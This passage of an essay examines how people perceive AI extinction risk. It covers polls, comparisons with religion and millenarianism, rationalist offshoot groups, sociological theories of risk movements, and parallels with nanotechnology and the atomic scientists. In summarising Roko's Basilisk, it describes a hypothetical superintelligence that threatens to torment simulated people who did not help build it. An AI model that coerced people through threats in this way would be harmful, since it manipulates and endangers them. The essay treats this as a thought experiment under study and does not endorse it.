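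The 73% of Americans who told Quinnipiac they were concerned do not necessarily expect extinction. Someone who puts the risk at 1% could reasonably be "somewhat concerned", and people may express concern about a danger because a pollster has just mentioned it. When the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, asked people in 2025 to compare their worries about AI, extinction came last in every demographic group. The two results are compatible, because a person can be concerned about human survival and more concerned about their job. For campaigners, though, Quinnipiac's figure suggests that they can talk about extinction directly, while Seismic's result supports Sherman's indirect approach.

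Campaigners also tend to draw conclusions from polls that the questions don't support. PauseAI says most people already agree that advanced AI development should be paused, but people who think AI is developing too fast may only want it to slow down.

The polls also do not show that the campaigns changed anyone's mind. Even if every view of the sponsored *SciShow* episode came from a different American adult, the episode would have reached under 1% of the country's more than 260 million adults. People could also have formed opinions by using chatbots, worrying about work, reading about AI incidents or hearing company executives warn about their own products. Campaigners may have influenced the public indirectly through journalists and politicians, but public unease could equally have made the campaigns possible.

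### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

AI ethics researchers have long complained that talk of existential risk distracts from AI's immediate harms. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total, in the United States and Britain, and registered their plans in advance. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits, and then said how worried they were about various dangers.

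Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation, than about catastrophe. Headlines about catastrophe made them more worried about it but no less worried about immediate harms. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the complaint, that people have a fixed amount of worry and so worrying about extinction leaves less for other harms. It also suggests that campaigners can raise concern about extinction, at least for the duration of a survey.

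But reading a few headlines is different from years of campaigning, and people can worry about several risks at once more easily than they can fund or legislate on them all. A foundation that spends a million dollars on alignment can't spend it on addressing biased loan decisions, and a legislature has limited time for hearings. Merve Hickok, who runs the Center for AI and Digital Policy, worries about this competition. She told The Philadelphia Inquirer that money pouring into the rival camps has polarised the field, so officials either embrace AI safety or push back against it at a time when AI's effects on civil rights need more attention.

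## Is AI catastrophism a religious movement?

Warnings that AI may soon destroy the world remind many people of religious preaching. Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, cites a list of more than 200 predicted dates for the end of the world, most of them from Judaism, Christianity and Islam, and places the AI "doomers" in the same tradition. People who call AI catastrophism a religion may mean that its ideas descend from religious ones, that it does for its members what a religion does, or that its members hold their beliefs on faith. Each claim needs different evidence, and all three could be true even if the predicted catastrophe happened.

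### Heaven in a computer

The best-known comparison is *Apocalyptic AI*, by the scholar of religion Robert Geraci (2008). He found the same pattern in popular books on robotics and AI, chiefly those of Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, and in ancient Jewish and Christian texts such as the Book of Revelation.

The ancient writers divided the world into good and evil, while Moravec and Kurzweil divide it into mind and body, or machine and biology. Both groups feel alienated from the world. Jews and Christians suffered under hostile rulers, and the AI writers resent brains that learn slowly and bodies that die. Both look forward to a new world. In Revelation it is a new Jerusalem, and in Moravec's work it is a "Mind Fire" of machine intelligence that spreads across the universe. People need new bodies to live there, so the ancient writers expect God to raise the dead in glorified form, and the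 AI writers expect people to copy their minds into machines. The ancient writers rely on God to bring all this about, whereas Moravec and Kurzweil rely on evolution.

This comparison fits people who are hopeful about AI better than those who fear it. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone, with nothing afterwards, has no new world or new body to look forward to. Thelot tries to include the pessimists by casting the alignment researcher as the saviour and superintelligence as the Antichrist, who deceives people before trying to destroy them. In this version, discontent and prophecy lead to a time of trials, then a threat to human survival, a rescue and a utopia.

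Thelot concludes that the resemblance makes the warnings less important for policy. But one of Thelot's examples of the pattern is an approaching asteroid that scientists figure out how to divert just in time. Astronomers could find a real asteroid like this, and their warning would fit the pattern as well as a false one would.

The resemblance may still be weak evidence against a warning. Suppose 90% of false extinction warnings and 60% of true ones follow this pattern. Someone who gave a warning a 20% chance of being true should lower that to about 14% after noticing the pattern. They would learn much more from the forecasters' record. Climate scientists also predict disasters, but Zeke Hausfather and colleagues (2019) checked 17 old projections of global warming and found that ten closely matched what happened.

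### Hughes's family of expectations

In *Millennial tendencies in responses to apocalyptic threats*, James Hughes (2008), the transhumanist who had urged his movement to support regulation, studied how millenarian expectations distort people's judgement of risk. He calls millenarianism "millennialism" and includes in it the hope that a redeemer will defeat the wicked and raise up the righteous. He finds millennialism in many cultures, and in revolutionary socialism and fascism as well as in religion.

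*James Hughes on Apocalypticism and Millennialism* (Cannon, 2008) lists four tendencies that Hughes warns of and restates them for Mormons. The table adds examples from AI.

| Tendency | Bias | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Utopian optimism | Underestimating the danger | Extropians who dismissed catastrophe as easy to fix |
| Apocalyptic pessimism | Overestimating the danger | Someone who treats extinction as certain on thin evidence |
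| Fatalist passivity | Treating the outcome as settled, so that nobody tries to change it | Someone who thinks no war, law or depression could delay the singularity |
| Exclusive messianism | Trusting a chosen few to save everyone | A small institute that means to build the one Friendly AI |

Hughes put Yudkowsky's institute in the last group. The institute planned to build a machine that would protect humanity from other machines, and Hughes called this plan a form of magical thinking.

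Utopians and catastrophists belong to one family in this scheme because both expect a sudden, total change that makes ordinary plans seem pointless. They differ over how it will turn out, so a person can switch groups and still expect the change, as Yudkowsky did. CDAMM's *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Millenarianism* makes a similar comparison using Christian categories. It likens AI optimists to postmillennialists, who believe people will gradually build the golden age themselves, and calls the pessimists' view apocalyptic.

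The typology is a useful list of mistakes to look for, but it does not measure risk. A critic needs a good estimate of the danger from AI to know that someone is overestimating it. A person who gives extinction a 50% chance is biased towards pessimism if the evidence supports 1%, and towards optimism if it supports 95%. Hughes wanted people to separate well-founded estimates from the hopes and fears that come with them, not to ignore warnings. He thought millennial energy could be useful if it did not distort their judgment.

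### A conference and a forum

In *Identities, AI, Religion and Hope*, the anthropologist Beth Singler describes responses to AI as a spectrum from existential hope to existential despair. She had studied an example of each in earlier fieldwork.

Singler's example of hope was a two-day transhumanist conference at a British university in March 2016. A philosophical society founded by undergraduates organised it, and 50 to 60 people came, mostly young white men studying philosophy or technical subjects. Singler took part in the discussions and joined a group for newcomers, although she already knew many of the ideas. She kept the society, its speakers and the university anonymous.

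One speaker, whom she calls E, said there was a strong moral duty to eliminate unpleasant experiences in all sentient beings. E proposed using technology to make people happier from birth. When someone raised *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's novel about a society that drugs its lower classes into contentment, E answered that happier people would be more active and harder to dominate. Others discussed leaving Earth in bodies that might no longer be human. E also told the young academics in the audience that writing journal articles was not enough.

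Singler saw religious patterns in the society's search for one ethical rule that could guide every other decision. She thought its members described this ultimate good much as believers describe God. When she suggested this in the newcomers' group, members strongly denied it. She also thought their hope for a world without suffering grew out of anxiety, since people with that hope are usually distressed by the world as it is.

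Her example of despair was LessWrong, which she observed by reading without posting. She concentrated on Roko's Basilisk, a thought experiment by a member called Roko from July 2010. Roko imagined a future superintelligence devoted to doing as much good as possible. Because every delay in building it would cost lives, it would want people in the past to hurry. Roko suggested that it might therefore punish anyone who had known it could exist and had not helped, perhaps by tormenting a simulated copy of them forever. People who foresaw the punishment would start helping now. The threat worked only on those who had heard of it, so it was named after the basilisk, a mythical creature that harms anyone who sees it.

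The argument doesn't explain why the machine would carry out its threat once it existed, since torturing people could not make it arrive any sooner. Yudkowsky nevertheless removed the post and banned discussion of it, writing that it had caused "actual psychological damage" to some readers. The ban made the Basilisk famous. Yudkowsky later said that he had not believed the argument, but thought it wrong to spread an idea that might hurt people.

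Some LessWrong members noticed the religious parallels themselves. One compared the Basilisk to what they had heard in Sunday school. Others thought of Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. Critics suspected a scheme to frighten people into donating to Yudkowsky's institute, much as the medieval Church sold indulgences. But Yudkowsky banned discussion of the Basilisk on LessWrong, which makes that motive unlikely.

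Singler explains the fear of AI with an idea adapted from the anthropologist Mary Douglas. Douglas argued that things seem dirty or dangerous when they are out of place, like shoes on a dinner table. Singler suggests that AI frightens people because they perceive a mind where they don't expect one.

Singler's two cases can't show how common either mood is. She chose them as contrasts, and they differ in almost everything else, since one was a weekend in a lecture room and the other was an internet argument that she studied years later. The Basilisk was also unusual because its machine is benevolent and punishes people for not building it, whereas most AI catastrophists fear an indifferent machine and want people to stop building it. Some of her other examples of despair came from Twitter users who were reacting to a video of a jumping robot and may never have heard of LessWrong.

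Singler's fieldwork shows that some members recognise religious patterns in their own ideas, while others reject the comparison outright. She doesn't write as a complete outsider, since she says her position shifts with the issue and that her worry about AI-generated text crowding out human knowledge may bring her closer to the doomers.

### Did the ideas come from religion?

In *Science borrowed salvation from Christianity. Then came new religious movement*, an extract in ThePrint from one of his later books, Geraci writes that the salvation promised by science and technology has its roots in Christian theology.

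*The Hazards of Studying Secular Apocalyptic Thought* (Jones, 2022) explains why resemblance to religious texts can't establish religious influence. If a religious text influenced a writer, we would expect similar images in the writer's work, but those images could also have another source, just as a driveway could be wet because someone left a sprinkler on. Wars and plagues, for example, have given people plenty of material for imagining the end of the world. Jones also notes that people often use "apocalyptic" as a rhetorical weapon, because the word makes a view sound irrational before anyone has examined it.

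Other scholars propose different origins. In The Immanent Frame's *Digital intervention*, J. Barton Scott and Pamela Klassen trace Silicon Valley's "religion of technology" partly to the spiritual experiments of the Californian counterculture. Hughes emphasises the Enlightenment, whose thinkers hoped to conquer disease and death through science. All of these influences may be real, but we can't judge how much each contributed from a general resemblance that fits them all.

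Jones proposes counting only cases in which secular thinkers explicitly mention religious apocalyptic texts, figures or ideas. There are a few such cases in AI. Kurzweil put a joking picture of himself as a street prophet in one of his books. The Mormon Transhumanist Association openly treats technology as a way to fulfil prophecies of resurrection. Peter Thiel, once the lead donor to Yudkowsky's institute, lectured on the Antichrist in 2025, but he cast people who want to stop technology, such as Yudkowsky, as the Antichrist.

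None of these cases shows that the fear of extinction came from scripture. Kurzweil's joke shows only that he had noticed the resemblance. A reader can follow I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion without having heard of the Book of Revelation. By Jones's standard, we don't know how far religion influenced the catastrophists. Many had some contact with it. In a 2016 survey of LessWrong readers, 84% of those who answered the question held no religious views, but only 30% came from families without any.

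Even proof that AI catastrophism descends from religious belief would not settle whether its prediction is true. In his 2002 reply to Hughes, Yudkowsky pointed out that people had believed in winged angels long before the Wright brothers flew. The history of a belief matters more if it shows that people would hold the belief whatever the evidence. Their confidence would then not be evidence about AI, and we would have to judge their arguments without it.

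### What members get from it

AI-risk communities offer many members friends, moral rules, a purpose and a role in the story of the world, all of which a religion can also provide. Singler describes the effective altruists' pledge to give away at least 10% of their income as a form of secular tithing. Russell Johnson, who teaches religious studies, suggests in Religion News Service's *The grim satisfaction of AI doomsaying* that predictions of doom can be comforting. Some Christians find the end times reassuring because they believe that God controls what happens and that they are on his side, and people who foresee an AI catastrophe may likewise enjoy understanding what others have missed.

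This definition of religion is broad, since political parties, armies and football clubs provide many of the same things. It also fits a researcher who lives with other rationalists and discusses AI every evening, and so has something like a congregation, much better than an engineer whose only involvement is signing an open letter. Yudkowsky's *The Singularitarian Principles*, from around 2000, says its principles "surely are not articles of faith" and that nobody loses their status for rejecting one. That is unlike a creed, although a manifesto doesn't show how members treated people who disagreed.

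AI catastrophists also differ from many religious believers about who controls the end of the world. According to UBC's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe*, a 2026 study by the psychologist Matthew Billet and colleagues found that people who think divine forces control the apocalypse are less likely to support preventing it. Most AI catastrophists think that humans would cause the disaster and could still stop it. Mascareño (2024), in *Contemporary visions of the next apocalypse*, argues that stories about AI and climate change present disaster as inevitable yet avoidable if people act now, which helps to justify political action and spending. This pattern is also found in religion, since biblical prophets often warned people so that they would change their ways, but anyone would give the same kind of warning about a real danger that people could prevent.

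The benefits of membership don't affect what AI will do. Villagers who build flood defences together may make lifelong friends and find meaning in their lives, and the river may still flood. But people who would lose their friends, home and purpose by changing their minds have a strong motive not to, so outsiders should check their arguments extra carefully.

### Groups that took control of members' lives

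A few offshoots of the rationalist community came to dominate their members' lives. The most notorious is a small group that outsiders call the Zizians, which had fallen out with the wider community by 2019. American prosecutors have charged several people associated with it over deadly violence in 2022 and 2025. At Leverage Research, a Californian organisation that studied psychology and hoped to improve the world, staff spent long periods examining one another's minds. Zoe Curzi, a former member, wrote in 2021 that some came to fear "demons" and harmful mental influence from colleagues. Other former staff remember it more favourably.

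In *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025), Ozy Brennan, a member of the rationalist community, argues that LessWrong's founding essays seem to promise readers an art of thinking that will let them shape humanity's future. This attracts some people who want to be told how to live. The risk of a cult forming grows when they live and work together, lose touch with other friends and believe that everything depends on them. Rationalists also pride themselves on acting on strange conclusions that most people would merely find interesting.

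This explanation is plausible, but it relies on the memories of people who know how the groups turned out. Someone would have to count such groups among rationalists, political activists and yoga schools to find out whether rationalists produce more of them. These groups also reveal little about whether AI catastrophism is a religion, because most religious congregations don't control their members' lives, while some therapy groups and political sects do. Fear of AI was only part of what their members believed, and their leaders' conduct is no evidence about whether engineers can control a superintelligence.

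### Do members believe on faith?

Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello argue in *Belief in the Singularity Is Fideistic* (2012) that people who believe in the singularity do so on faith, without adequate support from reason or evidence. They treat the singularity, like the miracles of Christianity, as an event that would be very important but that nobody has seen and that is far away in time. People could justify belief in such an event by deducing it from premises that reason supports, or by inferring it from observations. Bringsjord and his co-authors find that belief in the singularity is justified in neither way, but they explicitly do not conclude that the singularity won't happen.

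Their charge seems too broad, because giving a bad argument is different from having faith. Good and Vinge gave reasons, and critics can say which premises they doubt. The evidence has also changed since 2012. For example, METR's study of Anthropic supports part of the process that Good described. It is much weaker evidence for the claim that a superintelligence would kill everyone, which still depends mostly on arguments about what goals such a machine would have.

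The charge fits some individuals, such as newcomers who accept the conclusion but can't follow the arguments. They rely on people they trust, as most of us do when we believe that continents move. That is reasonable if those people would change their minds when the evidence changed, so whether that trust is reasonable depends largely on what members do when a forecast fails.

### When the date passes

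People who expect believers to ignore failed forecasts often cite *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. Dorothy Martin, who lived near Chicago, had predicted that a great flood would come on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers. The psychologists and their assistants secretly joined the group. They reported that when neither flood nor saucers came, the followers who had waited together became more committed and began to seek converts, although they had avoided publicity before. Festinger explained this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs. Winning converts would ease the discomfort by making the failed belief seem more credible.

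Thomas Kelly (2025) checked this account against newly unsealed archives in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*. He found that the group had tried to win converts well before the date. After the date passed, Martin recanted, and the group stopped seeking converts and broke up. The researchers had also interfered with the group by inventing psychic messages. Riecken posed as a spiritual authority and later admitted that he had precipitated the climactic events. Kelly concludes that the book's central claims are false and that its authors knew they were false.

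Martin kept claiming for decades that she received messages from higher beings, so her wider beliefs outlasted the prediction. But the study is no longer good evidence that a failed date usually makes believers more fervent. Critics therefore can't assume that the missed dates for superhuman AI strengthened anyone's faith. Kelly's work also doesn't show that AI forecasters respond well to failure, since someone can hold a mistaken belief indefinitely by repeatedly choosing a later date.

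William Miller's followers responded in different ways when Christ did not return in 1844 as they had expected. Many gave up. Others decided that the date was right but the event had taken place in heaven, where nobody could see it, and some of these helped found the Seventh-day Adventist Church. Forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 will allow a similar comparison. If no such system appears, forecasters could admit that their methods were poor, or pick a later year and explain what they had got wrong. They could also insist that the system exists but a company is hiding it. That could be true, since AI companies do keep their strongest models private, but without evidence from inside a company the claim would closely resemble the Adventists' answer.

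## What does the case show about theories of risk movements?

Theories of risk movements may explain people who fear AI better than theories of religion do, because most of these people want governments or companies to act, while William Miller's followers waited for Christ to act. Sociologists developed many theories of risk movements to explain disputes over pollution and nuclear power. AI is a difficult new test of these theories because many of the people who raise the alarm work for the industry they say is dangerous.

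### Do groups choose dangers that suit them?

In *Risk and Culture* (1982), the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky start from the fact that nobody can guard against every danger, so people have to choose which ones to worry about. One community they describe, in what was then Zaire, suffered from fever, leprosy, ulcers and parasites but focused on barrenness, bronchitis and lightning. Douglas and Wildavsky argue that Americans are just as selective, and that a group tends to choose dangers that help hold it together.

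They divide American society into a centre, made up of the institutions that hold power, and a border, where protest groups form. Many border groups are what they call sects, meaning voluntary groups whose members treat one another as equals. A sect can't pay or order people to stay, so it easily falls apart. As a 1982 review in The New York Review of Books explained, members are more likely to stay together if they think of themselves as pure and the world outside as evil. The threat of global, irreversible damage is well suited to keeping them together.

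If Douglas and Wildavsky's theory applies to AI, alarm should be strongest in egalitarian groups with little power, and these groups should split often and argue about violence. PauseAI and Stop AI fit this description. They separated over civil disobedience, and one of Stop AI's founders reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. The Extropians also fit the theory, which places people who prize free competition in the complacent centre.

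But the alarm began among researchers and donors years before any protest group existed, and later spread to the heads of leading AI companies. Some proposed remedies are also far from egalitarian. MIRI's draft treaty, for example, would put a council of two governments in charge of the world's AI chips.

Douglas and Wildavsky's theory has trouble explaining why people at the centre are raising the alarm about their own work, which nobody expected the owners of nuclear power stations to do. The theory can accommodate wealth alone. According to Kirkus Reviews, Douglas and Wildavsky linked the growth of environmental groups to the growing number of affluent, college-educated citizens.

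*Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) also predicts from the theory that people's worries about different hazards should go together because they reflect the same worldview. Bostrom and Yudkowsky don't fit this well, as they fear AI but welcome human enhancement, which egalitarian critics of industry often distrust. A survey of community members about AI, nuclear power and genetically modified crops would test the prediction better than two prominent examples.

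The review's main objection is that some pollution is real. The Hima, cattle herders in Uganda, believed that people who drank milk too soon after eating vegetables would harm the cows, and this belief kept them apart from neighbouring farmers. The belief was false, whereas industrial pollutants do make people ill. The reviewer also thought that Douglas and Wildavsky could have drawn the opposite political lesson, that a world of fast-changing technology needs border groups to make others notice new dangers. A belief can be useful to a group without being held for that reason, so showing that fear of AI unites people does not explain how they came to fear it.

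### Who has the power to define a risk?

The German sociologist Ulrich Beck was more interested in who decides what counts as dangerous. In *On the Logic of Wealth Distribution and Risk Distribution* (1986), he argued that rich societies, which used to fight mainly over wealth, increasingly fight over the risks that come from producing it. People can't see radiation or traces of pesticide in food, so they depend on scientists, lawyers and journalists to define the risks, which gives these groups more power.

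In *Critical Theory of World Risk Society* (2009), Beck contrasts the people who take and define risks with those who bear the consequences and have no say. He also describes "organised irresponsibility", in which science, business and politics produce a danger together, so nobody can hold any one of them fully responsible.

AI fits both ideas closely. Anthropic, for example, redacted much of METR's most informative evidence, so the company creating a possible danger decided how much the public learned about it. Developers also spread responsibility among themselves when one argues that someone else would build AGI anyway.

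Members of AI-risk communities have some of this power themselves. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp point out that the dominant approach in their field defines existential risk as the loss of a very large amount of value rather than as human extinction. Under that definition, a comfortable world that never developed advanced technology could count as a catastrophe. Somebody has to decide how valuable the lost future would have been, a question most people have never heard of.

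Beck's theory is less helpful for explaining why AI executives warn about their own products. He thought that recognising a risk usually threatened the profits of those who caused it, giving them a reason to keep quiet. But he also described a "boomerang effect", in which modern risks eventually reach the people who profit from them. Factory owners can avoid their own smoke by living upwind, but moving away would not protect anyone from human extinction. On this view, rich people have as much reason to fear superintelligence as anyone else, and fewer worries about rent or wages to distract them.

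The order of events explains more of the anomaly, since many people in the field feared AI before they took jobs in it. Legg, Altman and Amodei all worried about AI before they founded their companies, and clubs and mentoring programmes have since prepared worried graduates for jobs in the field. Alarm among employees is weaker evidence than it looks, because the companies attracted people who were already alarmed. It is stronger evidence when it comes from someone like Geoffrey Hinton, who built neural networks for decades before he became afraid of them.

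### Is the alarm louder than the danger deserves?

*The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) seeks to explain why risks that experts consider minor sometimes cause great public concern. It likens scientists, news media and cultural groups to amplifiers, because each can strengthen or weaken the signal it passes on, and society responds to the signal it receives. *The social amplification of risk and low-level radiation* (Kasperson, 2012) adds that an event can have ripple effects far beyond its initial impact.

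The framework describes individual episodes well. The YouTuber who put "murder" in a video's title strengthened the signal. If OpenAI was as reluctant to discuss AI's drawbacks as a former researcher says, the company weakened it.

Nobody can say whether the public as a whole is too frightened of AI or too calm, because calling a fear amplified requires a reliable estimate of the danger. For radiation, physicists can measure the dose, and doctors have studied the effects for decades. For AI, the Forecasting Research Institute's concerned and sceptical groups gave estimates of the chance of catastrophe by 2100 that differ by a factor of more than 160. Someone who puts that chance at 2% is amplifying the danger if the sceptics are right and playing it down if the concerned group is.

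A writer for the James Hutton Institute, a Scottish research centre, raises the related problem that "amplification" can mean either that the coverage is out of proportion or that the danger itself has grown. A frightening video about AI might exaggerate the risk and also increase it, by persuading a government to start its own AGI project before a rival does.

### What turns a worry into a movement?

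The sociologists David Snow and Robert Benford argued in 1988 that organisers must diagnose the problem and say who or what is to blame, propose a remedy, and give people a reason to act themselves.

Theories that explain movements by whether people have a remedy they can act on fit the history of AI risk better than theories about fear do. Yudkowsky had argued publicly that AI was dangerous for many years before anyone marched about it. His remedy was technical research that very few people could do, so a nurse who accepted his whole argument could do little except donate. The open letter of March 2023 proposed a pause, which anybody could demand, and Meindertsma founded PauseAI within about two months. The timing doesn't prove that the new remedy was decisive, since ChatGPT had also made powerful AI much easier to imagine.

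Snow and Benford's first task, identifying a problem and who or what is to blame for it, also helps explain why company researchers and protesters find it hard to work together. A company with a good safety team is an ally if the main problem is that nobody knows how to align AI, but it is to blame if the main problem is that companies are racing.

Benford later found that American campaigners against nuclear weapons motivated recruits by telling them that the danger was severe and urgent, that action could work, and that they had a duty to take part. AI campaigners can easily argue that the danger is severe and urgent, but find it harder to show that action could work. A speaker who puts the chance of extinction at 99% gives the audience little reason to join, unless the figure assumes that nobody acts.

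### Can a warning sell the product?

The sociology of expectations studies how promises about a technology can help make it real. For example, if investors believe AGI is near, they pay for the computers and researchers that bring it nearer. Galanos's *Expectations and expertise in artificial intelligence* draws on documents from two earlier waves of AI hype (1960–1975 and 1980–1990) and on interviews with 25 specialists based in Britain.

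Warnings that AI could end the world can attract attention and money, because they imply that the technology is very powerful. *Exploring expanding expertise* (Galanos, 2019) traces how public warnings about AI by prestigious scientists, intellectuals and entrepreneurs between 2014 and 2018 influenced government documents in the European Union, Britain and the United States. Most of these people were famous for other work, and AI specialists were largely absent from the debate. Their absence is a less convincing objection to the warnings now that some of the best-known AI researchers have issued them too.

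In 2021 the historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined "criti-hype" for criticism that repeats the hype it attacks. His examples included critics of social media who believed companies' boasts that they could control users' behaviour and condemned the companies for it. Similarly, warning that a chatbot will soon outwit humanity may help to promote it.

This prediction is partly right, since fear of AI helped DeepMind and OpenAI find their first investors. But a warning is criti-hype only if the claim it repeats is exaggerated, and critics have to show that separately. The rapid growth in METR's time horizons suggests that at least some of the predicted progress was real. Fear can also put a technology's funding at risk, as happened with nanotechnology.

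### Nanotechnology: the feared machine never came

In 1986 the American engineer Eric Drexler published *Engines of Creation*, which described "assemblers", tiny machines that would build almost anything by positioning molecules. He expected them to make goods cheap and plentiful, repair human cells and perhaps revive people frozen after death. He also warned that assemblers able to copy themselves might escape and consume the living world, a possibility that became famous as "grey goo".

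The danger came from repeated doubling. If a replicator takes 1,000 seconds to copy itself, one machine becomes more than 68 billion in ten hours, after 36 doublings. Drexler noted that these machines would soon run out of materials. Like Good's intelligence explosion, the process stops once something it needs becomes scarce.

Drexler and Christine Peterson founded the Foresight Institute to prepare society for nanotechnology. They did not want to stop it, because they thought others would develop it anyway and that careful people should lead. Many Extropians read Drexler eagerly, and some of the first people to worry about AI had previously worried about nanotechnology.

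In 2000 the US government announced a large nanotechnology programme. It mostly supported chemists and materials scientists, who worked on very small structures and had no plans for self-copying machines. That same year, Bill Joy's essay in *Wired* made the fear of such machines much better known. The Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley then argued that assemblers were impossible, because the "fingers" they needed to move atoms would be too fat and too sticky. Drexler replied that his design needed no such fingers, and that living cells already build complex molecules. In their published debate in 2003, Smalley accused Drexler and his allies of having "scared our children".

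Drexler and a colleague argued in 2004 that nanofactories would not need free-roaming replicators, so nobody had a good reason to build them. No one has built a general-purpose assembler, and few people now worry about grey goo. Drexler later turned to AI, and *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) credits him with examining the risks from many interacting AI services.

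This case counts against the idea that frightening predictions always help a field raise money. Established scientists wanted the money that came with the word "nanotechnology", but the frightening predictions threatened their reputations, so they sidelined the person best known for making them. In AI, people who took such predictions seriously founded or funded several leading companies, so they were harder to exclude.

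### The atomic scientists: the danger was already real

The scientists who built the atomic bomb began with an argument that AI developers now use. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, drafted with the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that Germany might develop an atomic bomb. Many refugees from Hitler joined the American project so that Germany would not be first. By late 1944 there was good evidence that Germany had no serious bomb programme. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project, but almost everyone else stayed, which shows that a race can continue after the fear that started it has gone.

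In June 1945 a committee of scientists in Chicago, led by James Franck, warned that the United States could not keep its monopoly on nuclear weapons for more than a few years. They predicted an arms race if the country used the bomb without warning, and recommended first demonstrating it to the world in an uninhabited place. The United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

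After the war the scientists campaigned in public. They founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, lobbied Congress and helped defeat a bill they thought gave the armed forces too much control over atomic research. Congress put a civilian commission in charge in 1946. The scientists failed to achieve their larger aim of international control. Under an American plan that Robert Oppenheimer helped write, a world authority would have owned the dangerous materials and factories while countries shared the benefits of atomic energy. The Soviet Union rejected the version presented to the United Nations, partly because the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working.

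Some scientists deliberately used fear. The chemist Harold Urey began a 1946 magazine article by saying he was frightened and wanted to frighten his readers. The historian Paul Boyer later argued that this helped prepare the public for the Cold War, because frightened people could also conclude that their country needed more bombs. AI campaigners face the same difficulty when they tell governments that superintelligence would be the most powerful weapon ever made.

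| | Nanotechnology | Nuclear weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence when the public campaign began | A theoretical design | Two destroyed cities | Capable systems, but no catastrophe |
| View of specialists | Leading chemists rejected the design | They agreed that the weapon worked | They disagree about the danger |
| Main employer of those who warned | Small non-profits | The US government | Non-profits, universities and AI companies |
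| Could the warning help sell the technology? | It threatened research funding | The scientists had nothing to sell | Possibly |

The atomic scientists show that expert insiders can sincerely fear what they have made, so the anomaly is not unique to AI. Many of them also expected great benefits from atomic energy. But they had no financial stake in the bomb, which makes their motives easier to trust than an AI executive's, and the danger was much easier to demonstrate. Supporters of AI safety like to compare themselves with the atomic scientists, but critics could just as easily compare them with Drexler. Choosing between these comparisons requires judging whether superintelligence is more like the bomb or the assembler, which is the question in dispute.

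### Does explaining a belief refute it?

These theories all explain people's beliefs by social causes, and critics often treat such causes as evidence that a belief is false. The British sociologist David Bloor rejected this inference in *Knowledge and Social Imagery* (1976). His symmetry principle requires sociologists to look for the same kinds of cause behind true and false beliefs.

For decades, many geologists resisted the theory that continents move, partly because of their training and professional loyalties. Much of the evidence that eventually persuaded them came from surveys of the ocean floor, which the US Navy helped fund because it wanted to operate and detect submarines. Military money therefore helps explain why geologists came to hold a true belief. Similarly, Open Philanthropy's grants help explain why so many people study AI risk, but they don't show that those people are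 wrong.

The philosopher Larry Laudan objected that social causes are needed only when good reasons can't explain a belief. We don't usually look for a social cause when somebody believes that 7 + 5 = 12. Bloor could answer that people learn which reasons to accept, and that this learning has social causes too. For AI risk, the two views differ little in practice, because informed people disagree about which reasons are good. An investigator who looked for social causes on only one side would have to decide in advance who was right.

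Vested interests and social pressure can still make someone's opinion less useful as evidence, including a sceptic's. An AI developer may doubt the danger because regulation would cost money, and a professor may doubt it because the subject once seemed disreputable.

Members of AI-risk communities also explain why their critics disagree. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy lists several kinds of sceptic. Some have no relevant expertise, or are experts only in building AI. Some belong to organisations that doubt extraordinary claims on principle. Others haven't read the literature or know only weak versions of the arguments, and others have a conflict of interest or a psychological bias. The list doesn't include people who understand the best arguments and reject them for good reasons.

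Yampolskiy also answers more than 30 objections, so the typology doesn't replace argument. But the comparison of sceptics with people who deny climate change is unfair. Yampolskiy defines sceptics as people who doubt the "scientific consensus of the AI Safety community". People who aren't worried seldom join that community, so agreement among its members is much weaker evidence than agreement among climate scientists, who did not have to fear warming to enter their field. Yampolskiy concedes that the evidence about future superintelligence is weaker than the evidence about existing systems.

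A prediction based on the conflict-of-interest explanation also partly failed. Yampolskiy compared AI companies with tobacco and oil companies, which denied that their products were harmful. Two years later, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed the statement on extinction. They may still resist particular regulations, but their financial interests did not make them deny the danger.

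People who warn about AI risk and people who dismiss it explain each other's views in similar ways. Galanos doubted famous people who warned about AI because their expertise was in other fields, and Yampolskiy doubts famous people who dismiss the warnings for the same reason. Koçak and colleagues found more examples on Lex Fridman's podcast, where six guests said complacency and denial were delaying AI safety, and two blamed fear of AI on fiction and culture.

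Yampolskiy quotes the risk researcher Seth Baum's suggestion that people may reject warnings about superintelligence because a machine smarter than them would threaten their self-worth. A podcast guest in the study by Koçak and colleagues argued that the same threat makes men exaggerate the danger. If a threat to self-worth can produce both denial and alarm, finding it in someone is no reason to think their view of AI is mistaken.

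### What does the literature leave out?

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, applied sociological criticism to the academic literature on existential risk from AI. Their search of two large databases in September 2024 found 233 records. They removed duplicates and papers that did not fit their criteria, which left 81 peer-reviewed papers. At least two of the three researchers read each paper.

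Bareis and colleagues found that almost none of the papers discussed the social and material conditions that AI depends on, such as chips, investment, ownership and politics. Most treated AI as an agent that becomes steadily more capable by itself. Many also gave probabilities and dates, which Bareis and colleagues think make speculation look precise. One of the few exceptions compared uncontrolled AI to a market economy whose only goal is a return on capital.

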